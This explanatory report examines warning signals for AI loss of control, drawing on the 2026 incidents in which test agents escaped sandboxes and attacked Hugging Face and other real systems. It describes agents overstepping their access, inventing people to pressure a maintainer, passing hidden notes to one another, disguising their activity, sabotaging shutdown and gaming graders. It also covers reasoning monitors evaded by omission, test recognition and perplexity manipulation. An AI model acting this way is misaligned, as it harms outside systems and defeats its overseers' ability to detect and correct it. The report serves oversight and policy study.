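METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, disagreed with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 over the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and to other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

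Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A document published the day before had concluded, with stated uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the document assessed a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

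The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. Including expectations gives more lead time, because the company doesn't have to wait for a full year of faster progress. It also makes the threshold harder for outsiders to check, since they would need to know what the company expects and why. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the announcement came almost four months late. The policy says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

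On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Under the policy, meeting the research threshold does not automatically trigger such a pause, so an outsider who knew in advance that Anthropic would cross the threshold could not have predicted from the policy alone whether the company would pause.

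### What capability scores leave out

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades assess companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, and depend partly on the graders' judgement. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

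The criticism most relevant to choosing signals is that companies tracked little besides their own models. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for watching changes in the outside world, such as attackers becoming more skilled or dangerous help from a model becoming cheaper to get. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, because it also considered information from sources other than model tests. No company described a process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already listed.

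Few companies explained what they had left out. Cohere, an exception, excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and models that act or copy themselves without human control, arguing that research on the likelihood of such harm was immature. Immature research leaves the size of these risks uncertain, which is a poor reason to stop watching for them. The flu experts who gave an untested virus the lowest possible score made a similar mistake.

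Stelling and colleagues favour paired indicators. A key risk indicator measures the level of danger, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, or the company pauses development or release. For example, once a model can help a novice make a weapon, a company might require that attempts to get around the model's safeguards succeed less than 1% of the time.

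Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get such help, and the company has decided to accept no more than ten successes. Safeguards that fail 1% of the time just meet that limit. If 5,000 people try the following year, the same model and safeguards will let 50 through, and a company that watched only its model would not notice the increase.

Pairing also makes each signal useful by connecting it to a decision. But the thresholds have to keep the remaining risk acceptably low, so setting them still requires the risk estimates that companies find so difficult. None of the companies had shown that its thresholds kept risk that low, and none scored more than 10% for stating in numbers how reliable its safeguards against misuse had to be. Companies did better on protecting their models from theft, where several described the level of security they wanted.

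### Seven signs of losing control

In Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted the indicator lists of intelligence services to AI. It held four closed meetings between April and October 2025 with people from AI companies, research groups and universities, interviewed experts, and ran two exercises that simulated a crisis. It chose seven indicators:

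- scheming, or pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems
- deception that systematically gives people false beliefs
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources or access without permission
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing the wrong goal because it looked right during training
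- drift, or a gradual loss of safe behaviour during use

It also proposed a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has observed any of the indicators |
| 1 | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several studies find the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents show a consistent pattern, or two indicators appear together |
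| 4 | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, the system strategically conceals its actions, or measurable harm occurs |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs on a large scale |

This list covers behaviour that capability thresholds leave out, much of which could appear after release. The method for selecting signs is less convincing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say who took part and what kinds of discussion they held, but do not present a longer list of candidates, separate ratings or a rule for choosing among them. Closed meetings encourage frankness but make it hard to tell whether everyone agreed or a few people persuaded the rest.

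The seven items are also broad categories that can't be observed directly. To watch for "scheming", a safety team would first have to decide which entries in an agent's activity log count as scheming. The Institute partly does this for unauthorised resources, which could appear as unusual permission requests or unexpected network connections.

Several of the Institute's examples are hard to interpret as warnings. In one experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so it could keep working on a task. The Institute counts this as self-preservation. In follow-up tests, clearer instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the sabotage but did not end it for some models, so part of the original result may reflect confusion about which instruction took priority. In another example, about 12% of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code contained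 security flaws. Judging whether that indicates a misaligned goal would require at least the rate for similar code written by people.

The warning levels are also ambiguous. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this an isolated case, which suggests level 2. But they also link the behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and it involved concealment and harm. Those are conditions for level 4. They don't say which level currently applies.

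The number of reported incidents will also grow as more people look for them, as it did with the KGB's reports, so the level could rise from 2 to 3 even if each agent were becoming safer. The Institute hopes companies and governments will agree on how to respond to each level, but it has left the specific precautions to later publications. It acknowledges that by level 4, a dangerous system may already be in use on a large scale.

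### Twelve traces visible from outside

Governments and independent researchers usually can't read a company's activity logs. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) looked for traces that outsiders could collect from public or partly public sources. They reviewed research from several fields and interviewed 14 specialists, including cybersecurity practitioners, AI safety researchers and people who use public information to investigate weapons programmes or human rights abuses.

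They considered two kinds of failure. In one, an agent escapes and gathers resources for itself. In the other, an organisation deploys an agent legitimately, but the agent goes beyond what its operators intended. Their example of the second kind is a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. They want more early effort to go towards failures like this because such failures require no new capabilities.

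| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users that show goal-directed, disobedient or manipulative AI behaviour | High | High |
| Work far more thorough than the task requires, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Traffic to the companies that run advanced models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
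| Unexpected outside connections or copying | Low, but high with regulatory access | High |
| Purchases, budgets and official filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity and leaked credentials in public code collections | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security weaknesses | Medium | Medium |
| Statistical patterns typical of agents' infrastructure | Medium | Medium |
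| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low |

This selection is easier to examine than the Institute's because Bollinger and colleagues rate two qualities separately. Their ratings show that non-human pace scored badly because it is easy to imitate, while unexpected connections scored badly only on feasibility. A company's own safety team has the logs and could observe those connections much more easily, so the best ten signs for a company may differ from the best ten for a regulator.

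The ratings are still judgements without error rates. An assistant that rewrites a whole program when asked to correct one line does more than the task requires, but this is usually harmless. Published conversations also over-represent strange behaviour, since few people post ordinary ones. Bollinger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested their methods on a real loss of control, because nobody has confirmed one. They also think that nobody can detect such a failure in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone.

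Some of their interviews suggested monitoring the people who operate AI agents as well as the agents themselves. As an agent proves useful, its operators may check its work less carefully and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Capability tests would not detect this, but a company could look for it in its own records, for example by measuring how often reviewers approve an agent's work within a few seconds.

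### What companies must report by law

The laws deal mostly with harm that has already happened. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the code adds deadlines for these reports. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act was due to follow in January 2027. Amendments brought the New York act close to California's law.

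| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out | Tampering with or theft of a model that causes death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Largely the same as California |
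| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Near misses | Mostly not, but a serious breach can count without injury | Only certain deception | Largely the same as California |
| Internal testing | Disputed | Can count, but not deception in a test designed to provoke it | Largely the same as California |

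Suppose an agent leaves its test environment and copies itself to an outside server, but engineers shut it down within an hour and nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, the company would probably have to report this as a cybersecurity breach within five days, as long as the law covers the test. In California, the company would have to report it only if the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, so an open escape would not count. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

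California therefore excludes many of the precursors that would be most useful for learning. The American nuclear precursor programme and WHO's four questions both depend on reports of events that have not yet become disasters. One California provision could fill part of this gap. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. But each company decides what it assesses, and a summary need not describe every escape.

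The New York legislature's original bill was broader, covering some incidents without injury, such as a model escaping or acting on its own initiative, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amendments kept the shorter deadline but replaced most of this with California's narrower categories, so New York will probably receive fewer reports than it would have under the original bill.

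Independent experts drafted the EU code after consulting many companies, researchers and civil society groups, and the American definitions came out of political negotiation. These are reasonable ways to decide what harm a society wants to know about, but the legal texts do not rank possible warning signs or estimate how often each would come before a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which gives a company some reason to keep its promises vague.

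The European dispute over internal testing became urgent after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies. If the lawyers are right, the EU has a deadline for reporting a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems, but may not be able to apply it until the model is on the market.

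### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity is 10. Over N words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, where n = N, the formula is

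perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A lower number means better prediction. The measure takes little compute, and a company can track it throughout training without building a new test for every danger. Companies could also compare results if they all used the same text and counted words the same way.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay within the limit while its agents became much better at breaking into computer networks.

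## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about those signals?

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or computer systems without anyone asking them to. The Institute for Security and Technology had published its seven indicators of loss of control that February, so the incidents are a test of whether such a list would have helped.

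### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could turn real software flaws into working attacks, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep agents off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it puts on released models. According to OpenAI's later technical report, agents got out through a flaw in a service that supplied them with software. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might hold the answers to their tasks, and broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

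Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It shut the intruders out after two days and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, while investigating an alert about unusual account activity on its internal systems. That activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection if agents had not also triggered the internal alert.

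### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents involving six of those runs, or about 1 run in 23,500. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the test set-up built by the testing company Irregular left the connection open. OpenAI has disclosed that its models also reached the internet from a misconfigured Irregular test.

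In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. In the third, an internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. The earliest incident happened in April and went unreported for about three months.

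The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, in a set it had left out of the review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents, now in seven runs, and nothing else as serious. If each run produced one transcript, only about one flagged transcript in 1.3 million belonged to an incident. Internet access was a very weak sign by itself, but filtering for it let Anthropic set aside 98% of the transcripts.

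Four of the six runs behind the figure of 1 in 23,500 were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same target. Counting those four as one incident leaves three independent incidents, or a rate of 1 in 47,000. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 230,000.

### Three days at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed its own case on 4 August. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. (The Institute for Security and Technology gives a total of 17, with 15 by Mythos 5.)

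In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it had left.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July a general security monitor flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the exercise itself. It found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on somebody being alert.

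Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That is nearly 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's July review. The two rates measure slightly different things, but a gap this large suggests that the base rate depends heavily on the model, its access and the task. A safety team can't apply a rate from one kind of test to another.

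### The signs that came earlier

OpenAI had two months of warning before the Hugging Face break-in.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in a shared service asking other agents for a file | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
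| 5 July | Investigators find that agents have taken control of the shared service, which had crashed | OpenAI takes it offline, repairs the flaw and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route | None until the alert of 19 July |

Earlier models had shown weaker warning signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's account, previous models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up. Another internal model had spent about an hour finding a way out so that it could post its work publicly, despite instructions to post only to an internal channel. An analyst in the American nuclear precursor programme would have asked what was still preventing such attempts from leading to an accident. The models that gave up were stopped partly by their limited skill or persistence, and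 OpenAI was training the later research model to be more persistent.

OpenAI's report does not identify anyone whose job was to watch for agents leaving their sandbox or passing notes. Different people saw parts of the problem, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not learn of the agents' message board, or grasp its importance, until later. Nobody had decided in advance what such a note would mean, so the staff on call in June had to decide for themselves whether it mattered.

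In July the company treated the takeover of its shared service mainly as a software fault. It fixed the flaw and told the manufacturer, but the agents still had the same tasks and tendency to look for a way around them. They were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

Stopping in June would have cost little by comparison. Suppose halting the test to investigate would have cost $100,000 and prevented a break-in costing $10 million. Stopping was then worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in was above 1 in 100. OpenAI has since begun to specify which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop an experiment. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive an urgent alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false.

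OpenAI also found warning signs in training, but only afterwards. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more frequent. Unauthorised messages between agents became more serious but not more frequent, so a team that only counted them would have missed that agents were increasingly sharing data they should not have shared.

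OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period.

Capability scores had worked reasonably well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and hacking tests had already given good reason to expect that models could carry out such an attack. But OpenAI could not tell from those scores that its agents had started trying to carry one out.

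### Did the lists cover what happened?

The table compares the seven loss-of-control indicators with the three disclosures. It starts from the Institute for Security and Technology's assessment and adds details from the organisations' reports.

| Indicator | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resources or access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
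| Deception | Attempts to fool automated graders | No concealment found | Fake identities |
| Manipulation | Unclear | None reported | Pressure on a maintainer |
| Scheming | Arguable | None found | Arguable, since an agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless |
| Self-preservation | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Drift during use | None reported | None reported | None reported |

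The list covered the main behaviour in every case, which counts in its favour. But its seven categories are so broad that almost any serious incident would fit at least one, and the comparison includes no harmless runs, so it can't show how well the categories distinguish serious incidents from harmless behaviour.

The 12 traces that Bollinger and colleagues proposed for outside observers are more specific, and several of them appeared. Unexpected outside connections occurred in all three disclosures. Bollinger and colleagues had expected these to be visible mainly to people with privileged access, and AISI's security team did catch its agents this way. Agents also left traces in public code collections, exploited a supplier's weakness, and applied great skill to a trivial goal by breaking into a company to cheat on a test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half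 days, an average of nearly three a minute, day and night. Bollinger and colleagues had given such an inhuman pace a low value as a sign.

A later investigation supports the idea that outsiders can follow such traces. In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours examining reports that OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September. Using only public data, they found evidence that the agents had accessed some systems. Some records were missing, and they could not rule out access to sensitive data. Because the activity had already been reported, their work tested whether outsiders could investigate a known case, which is easier than discovering one.

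Neither list included what may have been the most useful sign, a task that the agent could not complete as intended. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. AISI reports that faulty instructions in a number of its runs misled the agent into believing that it had to go beyond the exercise to succeed. Anthropic admits that it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real.

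A company can look for this sign before a run begins, and the agent can't hide it. It is a good reason to watch a run more closely, but it would make a poor tripwire, because developers need some tasks that their models can't yet do, and AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

### Was this really Level 2?

The Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents at Level 2 on its scale (isolated incidents in real use). It argues that the agents' behaviour had spread beyond testing because it reached systems that real organisations depend on.

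A sceptic could argue for Level 1 (research and controlled tests only), because all the agents were taking tests, with some safeguards turned off. AISI points out that nobody can buy the models in the form it tested. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

This objection is fair against claims about ordinary users, but weaker against claims about the AI companies themselves. The people and companies the agents targeted had not agreed to be part of a test. OpenAI also says that research often runs without the safeguards it puts on its products, so these conditions were fairly normal for an unreleased model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the AISI exercise. Mythos 5 often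 attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The scale's wording also supports a higher grade. The Institute finds unauthorised access, deception and manipulation together in the AISI case. Under its February scale, two indicators together are enough for Level 3, and three in one case for Level 4. The Institute doesn't explain in its August commentary why those conditions don't apply. It says that incidents reach Level 2 when several indications in real systems point to the same indicator, which sounds closer to the "consistent pattern" of Level 3.

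Careful readers could therefore defend any level from 1 to 4 on the same facts. That ambiguity may be tolerable in a commentary meant to draw attention to a problem, but a company that tied a costly action to such a scale would have to argue about the level before acting.

A single grade also hides differences that matter for choosing signs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests reading the events as three kinds of failure instead of one escalating series. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, Anthropic's found a connection that should have been closed, and AISI's misused access they had been granted. Monitoring for escape attempts might have caught the first failure, and a routine check of the connection would have prevented the second. Only monitoring what the agents did online could have caught the third.

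### Counting incidents from public posts

The Loss of Control Observatory, which AISI funds, looks for incidents in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) describe its method in *Scheming in the wild*. They searched the social network X for posts that matched terms related to AI and scheming and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation with an AI system. They scored each report out of nine, kept those that scored at least five, and merged duplicates. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from 183,420 transcripts. The count includes behaviour that is only related to scheming, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

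Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole rise in incidents. But the comparison does not account for how much people used agents or how much autonomy they gave them. If agent use also grew 4.9-fold, the chance of an incident in any one session would not have changed.

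Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives about 1 in 263, but this isn't the rate of misbehaviour, because the researchers chose search terms that would find it.

The Observatory counted more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage on the OECD's incident monitor. The summary does not include a comparable figure for how much people were discussing the subject. News coverage of the Hugging Face break-in during the second half of July may have prompted users to look for bad behaviour and post what they found.

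Public posts can show within minutes, and without a company's cooperation, that a behaviour happens outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane and his colleagues found agents that got around safeguards and lied to users, but they found no catastrophes. Such posts are much less likely to reveal what happens inside an AI company. None of the agents in the summer's disclosures was working for a member of the public who could have posted a screenshot, so the Observatory would probably have missed the early stages of all three.

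### METR's catalogue

METR collects fewer cases and examines each more closely. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously.

METR grades each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. These tiers are easier to act on than the Institute's levels, because a company can compare them with the oversight it has. Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

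The catalogue can't show whether incidents are becoming more common. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations and included only the most interesting cases. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, which probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how badly its models behave. METR also says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Anthropic, for example, had missed the January case in its records.

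No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concluded that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases "if applied". OpenAI had been monitoring models' reasoning since before the summer, but it focused on agents that wrote code for its staff and paid less attention to research runs like the ones that reached Hugging Face.

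## What happens when a signal is gamed, hidden or disbelieved?

OpenAI believes that monitoring its models' written reasoning would have caught the Hugging Face break-in more than a day early. This monitoring works only while models keep writing down what they are doing, and training can make them stop.

### A penalty on the wrong text

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes discovers shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem. Developers penalise these shortcuts when they find them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google mistakenly applied such a penalty to the model's reasoning.

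Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

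Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts early in the run and 126 late, in line with the change in its solutions. A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned, and no others, would catch 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so its sensitivity would fall from 89% to 64%. The team would see slightly fewer alarms and might conclude that the model was improving. A team that only counted suspicious words would be misled much more.

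Google cites this result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who sees a shortcut in the reasoning can fix the task that rewarded it, without giving the model a new incentive to leave shortcuts out. It also helps to monitor a signal that doesn't depend on the reasoning, such as the solutions themselves, which revealed the increase in this case.

One small run and one comparison can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere. Avoiding the penalty may not be enough either, because some models can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew when the model came out because the test for this ability did not yet exist.

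### The dispute over perplexity

Companies have a reason to distort a signal if a bad reading would cost them money. This is one of the main worries about using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to limit AI development.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and suggested common limits that developers would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

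The scores are informative. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The sample was small, though, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement.

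Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, calls pretraining loss, which is the same logarithm, "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, lists them.

Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning after it has learned to predict text. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

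Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A limit might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models, especially once a limit gives them a reason to put more effort into later training.

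Kaplan's second objection is that companies could manipulate the score. A limit would forbid low perplexity, so a company would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero. The perplexity formula multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a text, so a single zero makes the perplexity infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick easily, but there are probably subtler ones.

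Scores can also differ without any cheating, because models divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1 in 16. One splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1 in 4 each, for a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into four tokens with a probability of 1 in 2 each, for a perplexity of 2. The second looks much closer to the limit, although both predict the word equally well. Measuring perplexity per character on a shared text would remove this difference.

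The third objection is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with rewards) and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Larsen and colleagues accept much of this but still support a limit. They would have independent auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities the company had hidden. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the rule. They are more worried that companies would keep finding better training methods without using them, and could then advance very suddenly if the limit ended.

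The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Perplexity seems worth publishing as an indicator, but it would make a poor tripwire by itself, because a company has an incentive to manipulate it as soon as crossing the limit would hurt the company.

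### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it also makes a signal unreliable, even if its developer has done nothing wrong. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests as their perplexity falls.

Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises. If a dangerous tendency appears in a share s₀ of the tests it takes for real and s₁ of those it recognises, the sensitivity of testing is

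s = (1 − r)s₀ + rs₁

Suppose a test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time when the model doesn't recognise the test (s₀) and 5% of the time when it does (s₁). Overall sensitivity is then 47.5% if the model recognises half its tests, and 13.5% if it recognises 90% of them. Suppose also that the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, and that a team initially thinks there is a 10% chance the model is dangerous. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 1% if the model recognises no tests, but only to about 9% if it recognises 90% of them.

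Running more tests adds little if they share a giveaway that lets a dangerous model recognise them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous model recognises every test for this reason, and otherwise it recognises none. One clean result then lowers the estimated probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to 5.8%, and ten clean results lower it only to 5.3%. If the model instead had a separate 50% chance of recognising each test, ten clean results would lower the probability to about 0.03%. The team therefore learns more from a few very different tests than from a hundred variations on one design.

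Test recognition can also cause false alarms. A model that treats a test as fictional may do things there that it would refuse to do to real people. An evaluator who finds that a model recognised a test therefore can't assume that it behaves worse outside the test.

Developers can measure how much a model's behaviour changes as they make a test more realistic. They can also watch ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognise, and rely on records that the model can't alter. But signs from ordinary use arrive later, which leaves less time to respond. A team with good reason to think a model recognised a test should record the result as missing instead of as a pass.

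### Warnings between rivals

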